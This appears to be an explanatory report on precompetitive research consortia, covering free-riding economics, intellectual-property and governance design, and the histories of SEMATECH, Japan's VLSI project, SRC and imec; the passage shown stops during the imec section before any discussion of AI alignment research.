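# Precompetitive research consortia in pharmaceuticals and semiconductors, and what they suggest for shared AI alignment research

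## What precompetitive research is and why rivals share it

Precompetitive research is research that competing firms do or fund together because they do not expect to compete on its results. Typical subjects are measurement methods, reference data and software that every firm in an industry needs and few customers see. The firms still compete on what they make with the results. They usually do this research through a consortium, a standing arrangement in which several organisations, including rivals, share the cost and results of research. Universities, charities and government agencies often join too.

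The practice is common. *Pre-Competition* (Contreras and Vertinsky, 2016) finds it in semiconductors, advanced materials, software, cars and pharmaceuticals. American firms formed 575 research joint ventures between 1985 and 1994 (Mowery, *Collaborative R&D*, 1998). In medicine, *Reflections on the Future of Pharmaceutical Public-Private Partnerships* (de Vrueh and Crommelin, 2017) reports that new partnerships with several public and private members rose from an average of 8 a year in 2001–2003 to 54 a year in 2011–2013. Some of these are not precompetitive, because they exist to develop a particular drug or vaccine for poorer countries.

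### An agreement among firms

The term "precompetitive research" has no generally accepted definition. Contreras and Vertinsky, two American law professors, surveyed how drug companies and US health agencies use it. Some meant a type of data, others a rule about publishing results, and others the involvement of a university or a public body. One industry alliance uses it for data that are "essential to innovation, but provide little competitive advantage". Whether something provides a competitive advantage depends on what a firm sells, so firms in one industry can share a result that firms in another would keep secret.

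Biomarkers are a good example. A biomarker is a measurable sign in the body, such as the level of a protein, that helps to predict the course of a disease. At a 2010 workshop, recorded in the Institute of Medicine's *Requisites for Successful Precompetitive Collaboration* (2011), Aidan Power of Pfizer included biomarkers of prognosis among the things that drug companies could research together. Pfizer sells drugs, and a better marker helps both it and its rivals. Marcia Eisenberg of LabCorp, one of the two large American diagnostic companies, said at the same workshop that her industry would struggle to be open about its assays, the laboratory tests it sells. She explained that competing laboratories often use the same technology and differ mainly in their procedures. She saw little harm in sharing much of LabCorp's information on operating procedures but expected its legal and compliance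 staff to disagree, so even people within a single firm may disagree about what can be shared.

Contreras and Vertinsky similarly observe that drug companies treat many research tools as general inputs, while the companies that make the tools compete fiercely over them. In the industry's newer and broader uses of the word, they write, precompetition is "an industry choice rather than an objective standard". Work with a single technique can involve both shared and secret knowledge. In *“Open science” meets commercial realities* (2025), an interview study of synthetic biologists in Australia, one scientist noted that the CRISPR gene-editing method is public, but said they would keep secret a cell strain made with it to produce a particular chemical. "You only need that information if you want to compete with that company," the scientist said.

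Precompetitive research need not be early-stage or public. Drug companies have worked together on the side effects of medicines already on sale, and they compete over discoveries made years before any product. Mowery found that most industry-led consortia tried to protect the intellectual property they had created together, although officials at the US Food and Drug Administration and the National Institutes of Health tend to assume that precompetitive results will be open to everyone. The term has no standing in American antitrust law, and firms change what they count as precompetitive as their industry changes.

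### Why rivals share

The simplest reason rivals share research is to avoid each paying for the same thing. At another workshop, summarised in the Institute of Medicine's *Extending the Spectrum of Precompetitive Collaboration in Oncology Research*, Bryn Williams-Jones of Pfizer complained that drug companies had all built "overlapping very similar IT systems" to handle their research data. None of them sold those systems, and he argued that building one properly in the public domain would help every firm. Pooling resources also lets firms afford equipment or studies too large for any of them alone.

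Rivals also share research because of spillovers, which are benefits from one firm's research that reach other firms without payment, as when staff change jobs, papers are published, or rivals take a product apart. A firm that expects spillovers will spend less on research than the research is worth to its industry. If the likely beneficiaries fund the research together, benefits that would have leaked to outsiders go to firms that have paid their share. By this argument, consortia should favour fundamental, long-range work, where leakage is greatest. But Mowery (1998) found that most industry-led consortia focused on research with a horizon of only three to five years, which suggests that spillovers were not their members' main concern.

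Firms may also need a common standard or toolset before a market can grow. *Models for an Ultraviolet-C Research and Development Consortium* (Poster, Postek and colleagues, 2022) describes this problem among makers of ultraviolet lamps that disinfect hospital rooms. Hospitals cannot easily compare the devices because the industry has few standard tests and little data on the dose that kills each pathogen. Every manufacturer needs that data, and buyers have more reason to trust a test the whole industry accepts than one devised by a single seller. But Mowery warned that a common technical vision reduces the number of approaches anyone tries, which is risky when a field is young and nobody knows which approach will work.

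### A shared tool, with and without free riding

Suppose five firms each need the same new measurement tool, which costs $20 million to develop. If each firm develops its own, the industry spends $100 million on five nearly identical tools. If the firms develop one together and split the cost equally, each pays $4 million and saves $16 million.

Now suppose one firm uses the finished tool without paying, perhaps because the consortium has published the design. Economists call this free riding. The other four firms now pay 5 million dollars each. Each still saves 15 million compared with working alone, so they may well go ahead, but they have given a competitor a 5 million dollar cost advantage in the market where all five sell.

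The harm this causes depends on how much the tool is worth to each firm. The table shows each paying firm's gain, in millions of dollars, in two cases.

| Firms that pay | Cost to each payer | Gain if the tool is worth 30 | Gain if the tool is worth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.0 | 26.0 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 5.0 | 25.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 6.7 | 23.3 | −0.7 |
| 1 | 20.0 | 10.0 | −14.0 |

Free riding is most dangerous to research that no firm would fund alone. If the tool is worth 30 million dollars to each of the five firms, any of them would build it alone if it had to. Free riding then changes who pays, and may cause delay while each firm waits for another to start. If the tool is worth only 6 million to each firm, none would build it alone, although together the five would get 30 million dollars of value for 20 million. Each firm would gain 2 million if all five split the cost, but 6 million if it were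 the only one to stay out. If two firms stay out, the other three would have to pay 6.7 million each, more than the tool is worth to them, and it would not get built.

The members can use secrecy or a licence to exclude anyone who has not paid. That protects the budget but keeps a useful result from firms that could have used it at almost no extra cost. Alternatively, an outside funder can cover part of the cost. If a government pays 10 million dollars of the 20 million, two paying firms are enough to keep the project going even at the lower value, since each would pay 5 million.

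### Secrets, and who can use the results

Many firms worry at least as much about what their own employees might reveal as about the money lost to free riding. When one American chip company sent an engineer to work beside her competitors, it told her to "listen, don't talk, and lock your file cabinet", as a speaker recalls in the Institute of Medicine's *A Lesson About Precompetitive Collaboration* (2011). The risk of leaks is greatest in horizontal collaboration, which is between direct competitors. It is usually smaller in vertical collaboration, which is between a firm and its suppliers or customers, because they sell different things.

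In *How Do Consortia Organize Collaborative R&D?*, Majewski examined the agreements of 142 joint research ventures registered with the US antitrust authorities. Members that competed directly in existing product markets were more likely to hire a third party to do the research. She argues that this lets them split the cost without letting their scientists learn from one another. Other ventures gave each phase of the work to a different member's laboratory, with little contact between the laboratories. Only about 15 per cent of registered ventures had filed their contracts, so the sample may not be typical. If it is, close rivals find it much easier to share costs than know-how, and some of the hoped-for exchange of ideas never happens. Firms can recover part of that exchange by using a trusted intermediary, a neutral party that handles members' secrets so that rivals need not see them.

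Even a result that every member receives is worth more to some than to others. In *Innovation and Learning* (1989), Cohen and Levinthal argued that firms do research partly to learn from competitors and universities. In *Absorptive Capacity* (1990), they gave that name to a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside information, take it in and put it to commercial use. This ability depends largely on what the firm already knows. A firm that has never worked on measurement may not be able to tell whether the shared tool is any good, let alone adapt it to its own factory.

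This reduces the savings. If each of the five firms must spend another 3 million dollars on its own engineers before it can use the tool, joint development costs each firm 7 million dollars instead of 4 million. Mowery found that members of every type of research collaboration he reviewed needed to do some parallel work in-house, and that small firms often could not afford it. An equal fee can therefore be a poor bargain for the smallest member, which gets less for it than the others do.

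### Four design choices

Any consortium has to settle where precompetitive research ends, who owns the results, who pays and who makes decisions. These four choices make it possible to compare consortia that otherwise look very different.

The precompetitive boundary separates what consortium members share from what each keeps private. Companies can draw it by having people from rival firms write the research topics together, so that a topic counts as precompetitive because the companies have agreed to work on it. In the Institute of Medicine's *Establishing Precompetitive Collaborations to Stimulate Genomics-Driven Product Development* (2011), a workshop participant attributes this method to a European drug programme. Companies can also share more than is in their interest. When someone at the workshop suggested sharing work up to the first proof that a drug helps patients, Stephen Eck of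 Eli Lilly objected that a successful drug would immediately become generic, free for anyone to copy, and that nobody would then pay for the large final trials.

Consortium agreements distinguish between intellectual property that members already own and what the project produces. Suppose one of the five firms already holds a patent on a sensor that the measurement tool needs. That patent is part of the firm's background rights, the intellectual property a member owned before joining a project or developed outside it. The finished tool, its test data and any new patents are the project's results, called foreground in older contracts. To use the tool, the other four firms need access rights, which are licences that let one participant use another's background or results on agreed terms. The terms might allow free use in research but require a fee for use in production. A firm that joins without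 settling them may find that it has paid for a tool it cannot legally use.

De Vrueh and Crommelin say that partnerships avoid disputes over intellectual property by keeping their work precompetitive. Defining precompetitive work cautiously does make ownership easier to settle, because members have less to dispute. But it cannot remove the conflict between protecting results, which gives firms a reason to join and invest, and spreading them so that everyone else benefits. Mowery thought this conflict was sharpest when public money was involved, and advised against broad patents and restrictive licences in those cases.

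Funding can come from membership fees, governments, charities or a combination of these. Members may also make in-kind contributions, which are staff time, materials, data or equipment given instead of cash. These can be worth more than money, since a company may have samples or instruments that nobody can buy, but they are hard to price. A firm that lends two engineers, for example, has an interest in overstating the value of their time. When public money is involved, the size of the private share also matters. Mowery reasoned that if firms pay very little, they have little reason to insist on useful work. If they must pay more than about three quarters of the cost, they may stay away or bring only projects they would have carried out anyway. He found little in economic theory or past experience to help identify the best share between those extremes.

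Governance covers who sets the research agenda, who may join and what happens when members disagree. Power listed some awkward cases, such as what a company receives if it joins after the others have paid for three years of work, or if it contributes less than they do. He remarked that "the political science precedes the real science," and estimated that two drug-industry consortia had each needed at least 18 months to get started.

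### How a consortium differs from other joint bodies

People sometimes use "precompetitive collaboration" for almost any joint effort. A set of slides from the National Academies lists eight models of it, including open source projects, prizes and innovation incubators. A research consortium is a narrower arrangement in which members jointly commission or carry out new research and agree on who may use the results.

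A standards body produces agreed specifications, such as those that let different companies' Wi-Fi equipment work together. Its members may contribute research, but its main job is to get them to agree on a text. A trade association represents an industry to governments and the public, and may publish guidance or run committees. A trade association for the ultraviolet industry has a healthcare working group with more than 100 members. Poster and colleagues point out that this group is not a consortium, because its members coordinate and exchange information but do not fund shared projects.

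In a patent pool, several owners license their patents as a package, to one another or to outsiders. The pool covers existing inventions and need not fund new research. A consortium may set up a patent pool later if its members hold patents that are useful only in combination.

Donors to a grant fund pay researchers to do the work. They need not contribute data or staff, or agree on anything except who receives the money. *Advice to early career nutritionists* (2025) draws a related distinction for scientists who work with food companies. In a public-private partnership, several companies and universities pursue shared research and can usually publish it with little difficulty. Under a sponsored grant, one company pays one academic group to study a subject that interests the company, and may ask for time to review the findings before publication.

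Organisations do not always keep to one type. Majewski describes independent, mostly non-profit research houses that run many projects at once, each funded by the members who choose to join it. The same house may do all the work itself on one project and only coordinate its members' laboratories on another, so she compared individual projects and their contracts rather than organisations.

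## SEMATECH: American chipmakers' joint research on manufacturing

American chipmakers formed the SEMATECH (Semiconductor Manufacturing Technology) consortium in 1987 because Japanese firms were better at making chips. Its members planned to develop manufacturing processes together, but within two years they switched to improving the machines they all bought from suppliers. The US Defense Department paid close to half the cost until the mid-1990s. MIT Technology Review's *Lessons from Sematech* describes how an American battery alliance and a federal solar energy programme later copied the consortium's design.

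### Losing ground to Japan

The American share of the world chip market fell from more than half in 1982 to about 38 per cent in 1987. Over the same years the Japanese share rose from 28 to 44 per cent, according to Fitch's *Sematech Expands its Role in Contamination Control*. Japanese factories were also more efficient. Factories make chips in batches on silicon discs called wafers. At a symposium recorded in the National Research Council's *The U.S. Experience* (2003), Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, recalled that Japanese companies got 98 per cent of their wafers to the end of the production line, while American companies managed 80 to 90 per cent. With the same equipment, a Japanese plant produced two to three times as many wafers in a given time. Moore said American firms were good at developing new devices but not at manufacturing them.

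Charles Sporck, who ran National Semiconductor, urged his competitors to act together, and their trade association asked the government for help. This was unusual for an industry that preferred to have the government only as a customer. In 1987 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, warned that the decline of American chipmaking could become a security problem. Flamm and Wang (2003), in *SEMATECH Revisited*, think this warning played an important part in the government's decision to pay half of SEMATECH's costs.

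The chipmakers incorporated SEMATECH in August 1987, and in December Congress authorised defence grants to it. The plan was for the federal government to contribute $100 million a year for five years and for members to contribute at least as much. The 14 original members were Advanced Micro Devices, AT&T, Digital Equipment, Harris, Hewlett-Packard, IBM, Intel, LSI Logic, Micron, Motorola, National Semiconductor, NCR, Rockwell and Texas Instruments. Together they had about 80 per cent of American chipmaking capacity, according to *Lessons Learned From SEMATECH* (1992), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office), which audits federal programmes for Congress.

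Only American-owned chipmakers could join. In 1988, SEMATECH turned away at least one Japanese company with American operations. Flamm and Wang name NEC, while *High-tech R&D subsidies* (Irwin and Klenow, 1996) names Hitachi. A 1984 law had already reduced the antitrust risk of joint research, but Clark McFadden, who introduced the National Research Council session, doubted that SEMATECH would have formed without the government, whose involvement made most companies feel they could not risk being left out.

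### From shared processes to suppliers' machines

The founders planned to spend more than 80 per cent of the budget inside SEMATECH, building and running a chip factory in Austin, Texas. They would demonstrate advanced manufacturing methods there in three phases, aiming to match Japan after the second and overtake it by the end of 1992. IBM and AT&T would each provide the technology for one type of memory chip.

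This plan soon ran into trouble. Moore recalled that some members expected to receive the next generation of technology, while others wanted joint research on manufacturing. The members also discovered that they could do little to improve manufacturing without running a factory at full volume, which made little sense because SEMATECH's by-laws forbade it to sell chips. Nobody was in charge full time. In spring 1988, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which oversaw the grants, told the board to appoint a chief executive or lose the money, according to a chronology by Benzmiller (2011) in *Assessing the Success of Dual Use Programs*. Robert Noyce, a co-inventor of the integrated circuit, came out of retirement to take the job.

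The biggest obstacle was secrecy. *The Evolving Role of Semiconductor Consortia in the United States and Japan* (Ham, Linden and Appleyard, 1998) says that SEMATECH changed direction mainly because members would not share the process technologies that gave them a competitive advantage. A process technology is a recipe of more than a hundred steps for turning a blank wafer into chips. Firms often master these steps by experiment, without a full scientific understanding of why they work. Two firms with the same machines can therefore get very different results, as Moore's comparison with Japan showed, and a firm with a better recipe has a strong reason to keep it secret.

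Work on machines was easier to share, since every member bought them and would benefit if they were more reliable. Early in 1989 SEMATECH found that its members expected to buy less than 40 per cent of the equipment for their most advanced factories from American suppliers. It concluded that those suppliers would not survive without a major effort to help them, and the members redirected the programme that year.

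SEMATECH's spending on projects with equipment makers rose from under $30 million in 1989 to about $130 million of a $233 million budget in 1991, according to figures that Irwin and Klenow cite. GAO's estimate for all outside research in 1991 is slightly lower, at 48 per cent of the budget. SEMATECH cut its work on manufacturing methods, dropped the testing and packaging of finished chips, and by 1992 was using only about 60 per cent of its factory's capacity.

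In *SEMATECH and collaborative research*, Grindley, Mowery and Silverman (1994) say that SEMATECH found its original aim of developing next-generation manufacturing technology hard to achieve, but that it produced significant and tangible results once it turned to the more modest aims of developing generic technology and strengthening the equipment industry. GAO also blamed poor planning. It thought the founders had promised more than they could deliver in five years on $200 million a year, and had paid too little attention to how fast American toolmakers were losing customers. Better planning might have sent money to the suppliers sooner, but it would not have made rival chipmakers willing to share their manufacturing recipes with each other.

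SEMATECH ended up treating general manufacturing tools as precompetitive, but not each firm's complete manufacturing process. According to GAO's *SEMATECH's Technological Progress and Proposed R&D Program* (1992), SEMATECH planned to provide individual process steps and generic methods from 1993 to 1997, and members would build these into their own proprietary processes. Members could discuss more than they had expected, and many found that they had been guarding similar trade secrets and struggling with similar problems.

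SEMATECH's members could also compare their factories without revealing much to each other. *Implementing the CHIPS Act*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes a practice called blind benchmarking. Members shared about 50 performance measures anonymously, so each could recognise its own figures but not anyone else's. One company discovered that it was paying more for electricity than any other member, and used the data to get a lower rate from its supplier.

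### Dues, votes and borrowed engineers

Each year, members paid 1 per cent of their semiconductor sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. The minimum was 2 per cent of sales for a company that sold $50 million of chips, and the maximum was 0.5 per cent for one that sold $3 billion.

SEMATECH argued that this was fair because the dues structure stopped large companies from dominating, and because every member had one vote on the board and equal access to the technology. Small companies viewed the arrangement less favorably. GAO spoke to executives of ten chipmakers outside the consortium, and most said they had stayed out mainly because they could not afford the minimum dues. According to MIT Technology Review, T.J. Rodgers, the head of Cypress Semiconductor, called SEMATECH an "exclusive country club".

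The founders tried to prevent free riding by making late joiners pay dues for every year they had missed. Otherwise a company could wait until the research had succeeded and then join cheaply. By 1992 the board had agreed in principle to drop this rule, but no company was seriously applying to join. Moore counted the lack of new American members among SEMATECH's disappointments. Members had to give two years' notice before leaving.

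Members supplied people as well as money. About 220 of the roughly 400 technical staff were on loan from member companies, for 6 to 30 months. These engineers were an important way of getting results back to the members. Executives said that technology spread most easily through personal contact, and an engineer who had worked on a project in Austin could argue for it at their own company.

This depended on whom the companies sent. At first, many didn't send their best engineers. William Spencer, who became chief executive after Noyce died in 1990, picked the people he wanted and pressed their bosses to release them. He later told the Institute of Medicine that companies had to reward returning staff, because competitors would otherwise hire them away. Some borrowed engineers also brought pet projects from their companies. According to CSIS, SEMATECH had to set up an investment council to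 stop managers from competing for contracts.

### Who owned the results, and who got them first

SEMATECH's early rules gave paying members a head start. A supplier that developed a machine with SEMATECH's help could not sell it to non-members for a year. SEMATECH also licensed its own technical knowledge only to members for two years, and then other American firms could use it for a nominal royalty.

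The one-year ban protected members from free riders, but it hurt the suppliers they were now trying to save. A toolmaker could not sell its newest machine to most of the world, while its Japanese rivals could sell to anyone. In 1991 SEMATECH replaced the ban with a right for members to order and receive new equipment first. Irwin and Klenow put members' remaining advantage at six to nine months. SEMATECH also dropped the two-year licence rule.

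Suppliers could now sell to the Japanese competitors of SEMATECH's members. Rockwell told GAO that American toolmakers had to compete worldwide, but that selling advanced machines to Japan reduced the advantage members hoped to gain. The president of VLSI Research, a market research firm, warned that non-members might get much the same benefits without paying. In setting its rules on early use, SEMATECH thus had to choose between rewarding its members and giving their suppliers a large enough market.

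Suppliers generally owned any intellectual property from their projects. Ham and colleagues explain that suppliers feared their designs would leak to one another if they all worked in Austin, so SEMATECH moved most equipment projects to the suppliers' own sites. In practice, members often had access to the results only in the sense that they could buy a better machine.

By April 1992 SEMATECH had announced 30 contracts to develop new equipment and 13 to improve existing equipment. It also tried to make chipmakers better customers. One supplier, Silicon Valley Group, had been trying to develop 28 subsystems at once for a single machine because several chipmakers wanted custom changes. A SEMATECH team ranked the requests and made the top ten the standard version, which cut nine months from the development time. The suppliers had a sister organisation, SEMI/SEMATECH, with 138 members and a seat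 on SEMATECH's board. Of the 26 suppliers whose executives GAO interviewed, 23 said their relations with SEMATECH's members had improved.

### What members got for their money

SEMATECH spent $990 million between 1988 and 1992, about 37 per cent of it on outside research and 35 per cent on building and running its own facilities. About 80 per cent of its research money supported projects expected to give usable results within one to three years, according to Poster and colleagues.

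In July 1992 GAO found SEMATECH on schedule to make chips with circuit lines 0.35 microns wide (a micron is a thousandth of a millimetre) by the end of the year, using only American equipment. According to Benzmiller's chronology, it reached this goal in January 1993. But the founders had promised world leadership, and SEMATECH and several members now expected only to match Japan in equipment.

VLSI Research credited SEMATECH with reducing Japan's advantage in yield, the percentage of chips on a wafer that work. The table shows its estimates.

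| Year | US yield (%) | Japanese yield (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 60 | 75 | 15 |
| 1987 | 60 | 79 | 19 |
| 1988 | 67 | 81 | 14 |
| 1989 | 74 | 85 | 11 |
| 1990 | 80 | 89 | 9 |
| 1991 | 84 | 93 | 9 |

American yields rose by 7 points in 1988, when SEMATECH was just starting operations, so it probably did not cause the whole improvement. Japanese factories were still ahead in 1991.

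Members disagreed about whether SEMATECH was worth the money. Six told GAO that they were at least breaking even. One of them, NCR, said that new technology had reached its production lines 9 to 12 months sooner. AT&T and Texas Instruments said they had broken even or better for the first time in 1991, and three other members gave examples of benefits but no overall assessment. These were the companies' own estimates, and Flamm and Wang note that members had never tracked the benefits consistently.

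Harris and LSI Logic told GAO that they had not received the returns they expected. LSI Logic and Micron announced in January 1992 that they were leaving, and Harris followed a year later. All three complained that SEMATECH had been meant to develop processes for more advanced chips and was now giving cash to equipment companies. Shifting its focus to suppliers had let SEMATECH work around its members' unwillingness to share secrets, but it also meant giving up research that some of them had joined for.

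### The failed rescue of GCA

SEMATECH's largest research effort was in lithography, the step that transfers circuit patterns onto a wafer. By 1991 Japanese companies had more than 80 per cent of the world market for steppers, the machines that do this. SEMATECH spent $145 million on lithography between 1988 and 1992, mainly with two American makers, GCA and Silicon Valley Group.

In July 1992 GAO judged this work a success, reporting that the two companies' new steppers had closed the technical gap with Japan. Digital Equipment had chosen GCA's machines for a new factory, and at least two other members had bought a more advanced model to develop their next processes. But GCA later shut down. CSIS says SEMATECH invested $75 million in GCA and calls it perhaps the consortium's biggest failure.

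A good machine was evidently not enough to save the company. SEMATECH's contracts gave members the right to order new equipment early, which helps a struggling supplier much less than a promise to buy it. CSIS concludes instead that an all-American supply chain was not workable. Critics at the time also faulted SEMATECH for trying to save American companies in an increasingly global business.

### The end of federal money and of independence

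DARPA wanted to phase out SEMATECH's special grant after the first five years. It proposed to give $80 million in 1993 and then make SEMATECH compete with universities and individual companies for research money. SEMATECH officials objected that this would favour research with a ten-year horizon over technology that members could use in two or three years. Ten of the 12 remaining members were unwilling to raise their payments to cover a cut. Congress renewed the funding in 1993, although GAO had pointed out that nobody had set criteria for ending it.

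In mid-1994 SEMATECH announced that it would give up the subsidy, which Moore said surprised people in Washington. The decision may not have been entirely voluntary, since Irwin and Klenow mention reports of an implicit agreement, dating from 1987, that the grants would end after ten years if the consortium succeeded. Flamm and Wang date the end to fiscal 1996, while GAO's *SEMATECH Enhanced Disclosure* (1995) refers to SEMATECH's intention not to seek certain federal funds after December 1996. By then the government had contributed about $850 million, according to Moore. Fitch expected the annual budget to fall from $180 million to the $90 million that members paid.

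Foreign chipmakers could supply some of the missing money. They also shared a problem that no company wanted to solve alone, which was the move to larger, 300-millimetre wafers. Intel and IBM had each led an earlier change of wafer size, paying suppliers to develop the equipment, and both decided that the costs had outweighed the benefit of being first. Developing equipment for the new size was likely to cost more than $10 billion. In 1995 SEMATECH set up an international subsidiary in which 13 companies from the United States, Europe, South Korea and Taiwan each paid about $2 million for an 18-month project. The project tested suppliers' machines but did not pay for their development.

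SEMATECH announced a broader subsidiary, International SEMATECH, in April 1998 and merged with it in January 2000, according to *Technology Roadmaps for Compound Semiconductors*. The combined body took the subsidiary's name. A few years later it had eight American and five foreign members. Companies were paying more than they had before the subsidy ended, which Flamm and Wang took as a good sign because companies were unlikely to pay more for research they thought worthless.

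CSIS is gloomier about the long run. It says that SEMATECH shrank when federal funding stopped, that foreign members only partly made up the loss, and that the remaining investment was too small to keep the organisation vibrant. SEMATECH also worked with the state of New York, which helped fund a solar manufacturing consortium that SEMATECH managed. The NanoCollege in Albany, New York, eventually absorbed SEMATECH.

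### Whether SEMATECH caused the American recovery

American chipmakers recovered. According to CSIS, their share of the world market rose from 43 per cent in 1988 to 48 per cent in 1994, while Japan's fell from 46 per cent to 36 per cent. Hardly anyone credits SEMATECH alone. Even Spencer, its former chief executive, told the Institute of Medicine that tariffs, exchange rates and trade barriers had mattered too.

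Exchange rates clearly helped American chipmakers. VLSI Research told GAO in 1992 that processing a wafer now cost about the same in the United States and Japan. It attributed this mainly to a stronger yen and higher Japanese costs for labour, land and finance, though American factories had also begun to use their equipment better. SEMATECH can claim some credit only for the better use of equipment.

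The 1986 trade agreement with Japan, which came before SEMATECH, was meant to stop Japanese companies from dumping chips (selling them at unfairly low prices) in the United States and other countries. It also required Japan to open its own market, which it did gradually during the 1990s. CSIS argues that the agreement allowed American firms to invest again, and that President Reagan's willingness to impose sanctions made Japan take it seriously.

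American companies were also changing what they sold. In the mid-1980s, before SEMATECH existed, Intel left the main market for memory chips and concentrated on microprocessors, the chips that run a computer's programs. Irwin and Klenow thought that the falling dollar, the trade agreements and the declining importance of memory chips explained more of the rebound than SEMATECH did, according to Reason's *No Thanks For Sharing*. Moore defended the public investment by noting that Intel now paid more tax every quarter than the government had ever spent on the consortium. But Intel's microprocessor business would have produced much of that tax without SEMATECH.

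South Korean competition may explain part of Japan's decline, though not why American firms gained. According to CSIS's figures, Japan lost 10 percentage points of market share between 1988 and 1994 while the United States gained only 5, so producers elsewhere must have gained the other 5. By 1995 Samsung was selling $8.2 billion of chips a year, more than Texas Instruments, according to figures in Ham and colleagues.

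The evidence that SEMATECH helped equipment makers, on whom it spent much of its money, is stronger than the evidence that it helped chipmakers. Motorola had expected to equip a new factory mostly with foreign machines, but after SEMATECH's work with suppliers it planned to buy almost 80 per cent of the machines from American firms. Intel planned to buy $150 million of equipment and materials from American firms that it would otherwise have bought abroad. By 1992, American equipment makers had matched Japan's market share. But the exchange rates that helped American chipmakers also made American machines cheaper for Japanese buyers.

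Flamm and Wang describe a study by Horrigan of how share prices responded to SEMATECH's technical announcements. The announcements raised the value of members that both made and used chips, such as IBM and Hewlett-Packard, but had little effect on that of specialist chipmakers such as Intel. Some non-members seemed to gain too. If investors judged correctly, much of the benefit went to companies that used chips in their own products, so a rise in chipmakers' market share would not reflect it. Statistical studies of members' research spending instead measure whether SEMATECH saved them money or led them to do more research.

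CSIS compares the recovery to a three-legged stool, supported by joint research, trade policy and the companies' own investment, and thinks it pointless to ask which mattered most. That description is reasonable, but it is little help to a government deciding whether to fund another consortium without similar trade policy and company investment.

The Defense Department's return on its investment is also disputed. Benzmiller argues that the government received nothing tangible because it had given up the power to set the research agenda. It wanted work on specialised chips and advanced lithography, but could not make SEMATECH concentrate on them. DARPA told GAO in 1992 that its main aim had been to strengthen the American industry, and that supplying technology directly to defence laboratories was secondary. The National Security Agency and a Navy research centre were still among the first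 to receive GCA's new steppers.

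## Chip research consortia in Japan, Belgium and the United States

Japan set up a chip research consortium a decade before SEMATECH. That consortium's success helped persuade the US Congress to pass the 1984 law that made SEMATECH possible, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *SEMATECH*. By 1984, American chipmakers were already jointly funding university research, and the government of Flanders, in Belgium, was founding imec, a public institute where many of the world's large chip companies now do joint research. In 2023 the United States tried again with a non-profit, Natcast, which closed within two years.

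### Japan's VLSI project

Japan's very large-scale integration (VLSI) project ran from 1976 to 1980 under the Ministry of International Trade and Industry. Very large-scale integration means putting a very large number of components on one chip. *The Man Behind the Scenes of the VSLI Project* lists the project's five members as Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric, NEC and Toshiba.

The companies sent researchers to a joint laboratory, where they worked with staff from the state-run Electrotechnical Laboratory. The project's main goal was to draw very fine circuit patterns with electron beams. Most of the research took place in the companies' own laboratories, according to the National Academies' *"Hybrid" Organizations*, although *The LSI Joint Research Laboratory and the Power of Cooperation* describes the joint laboratory as the centre of the project. The joint laboratory did the more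 basic work, while each company developed its own chips in competition with the others.

Even this limited sharing was difficult, because the companies had to learn to trust one another. Observers also thought the project's short-term aim of catching up with IBM made it hard to attract the companies' best researchers. Collaboration was easier at the Optoelectronics Joint Research Laboratory, where researchers from nine companies studied circuits that combine light and electronics from 1981 to 1986. This work was further from any product, and observers thought that this and the laboratory's neutrality led to unusually frank discussions between competitors.

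Accounts differ on how much the government paid towards the VLSI project. The museum says the government provided 29 billion of about 70 billion yen, or 41 per cent. The National Academies put the government's share at 60 per cent and add that the companies had to repay the money once they profited from the technology. On those terms, the government would bear much of the cost only if the research failed.

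The companies' research association filed 73 patent applications in the United States and Europe, according to GoodIP's patent listing *VLSI Technology Res Ass*. The count excludes Japanese patents and may include the same invention in several countries, so it is a poor guide to how much the companies invented together.

The Computer History Museum's *Consortia pursue storage R&D projects* attributes Japan's lead in memory chips in the 1980s to the project and a commercial phase that followed it. Japanese equipment makers also came to dominate the market for steppers, but these machines use light instead of electron beams, so any help the project gave their makers came from work outside its main goal.

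Much of this success came after the project had ended. A speaker at a National Academies symposium said there was virtually no collaboration in the Japanese chip industry during the 1980s. When the industry slumped in the 1990s, the government tried to repeat the VLSI project with many new consortia, as Fujimura (2009) describes in *Semiconductor Consortia in Japan*. They included Selete, a joint company with no direct government funding, and ASET, which the government funded entirely, according to the National Academies' *Findings*. Japanese chipmakers were therefore strongest when they collaborated least. The VLSI project may still have helped them, since research takes time to produce results, but the timing makes its contribution hard to separate from the companies' own work.

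### The Semiconductor Research Corporation

American chipmakers set up the Semiconductor Research Corporation (SRC) in 1982 to fund university research. University scientists do the work, so rival companies do not have to put their own engineers in the same laboratory. Whether research counts as precompetitive depends on how far it is from a product. A company that learns about a promising new material from a university still needs years of private work before it can sell a chip made with it.

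Companies have little reason to pay for such research alone, and SRC reduces the amount each one has to risk. *IP Models to Orchestrate Innovation Ecosystems*, a 2013 study of imec by Leten, Vanhaverbeke and colleagues, describes basic research as 8 to 15 years ahead of the market and says that most companies are reluctant to invest in it because the results are uncertain and hard to make money from.

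The research also trains graduate students the industry needs. SRC has tracked the supply of American electrical engineers and found that the number graduating fell significantly after 1988. Graduates can work for companies that never paid SRC, so some free riding is unavoidable.

SRC also ran SEMATECH's university research centres, according to CSIS, and from 1992 the two helped the industry write a national roadmap that forecast its technical needs over the next 15 years. A roadmap like this helps universities choose useful problems without any company revealing its product plans.

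In January 2025 SRC took on a much larger federal project when the Commerce Department awarded it $285 million to run an institute on digital twins. These are computer models of factories and machines that use live data from the real ones. More than 100 companies and universities registered as members. Commerce cancelled the award that December because it did not match the new administration's priorities, according to GAO's *Semiconductors* (2026). The institute closed in February 2026, and SRC laid off more than two-thirds of its employees.

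### Imec's contracts

Imec works with universities on basic research and with groups of companies on applied research, which is three to eight years from the market. The group projects are called industrial affiliation programmes, and imec launched the first two between 1992 and 1994. Once a technology is two or three years from the market, imec works on it with one company at a time.

For example, in 2005 Imec began its own experiments on 3D chips, which stack circuits on top of one another. This gave it background rights that it could offer to partners. In 2008 it opened a 3D chip programme and signed a separate contract with each company. Partners pay an entrance fee and then a yearly fee. In return they receive a non-exclusive licence to the results their contract covers. Companies that design or manufacture chips get results on design and manufacturing, while equipment suppliers get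 only those that concern their own machines.

Imec's contracts divide the results into four categories.

| Category | How it arises | Who may use it |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | Imec's researchers produce it alone, and imec owns it | Partners, under licence |
| R1 | Imec and one or more partners produce it together and co-own it | The co-owners freely, and other partners under licence if their contracts cover it |
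| R1* | A partner helps to produce it but does not want certain others to have it | Only the partners that the restriction allows |
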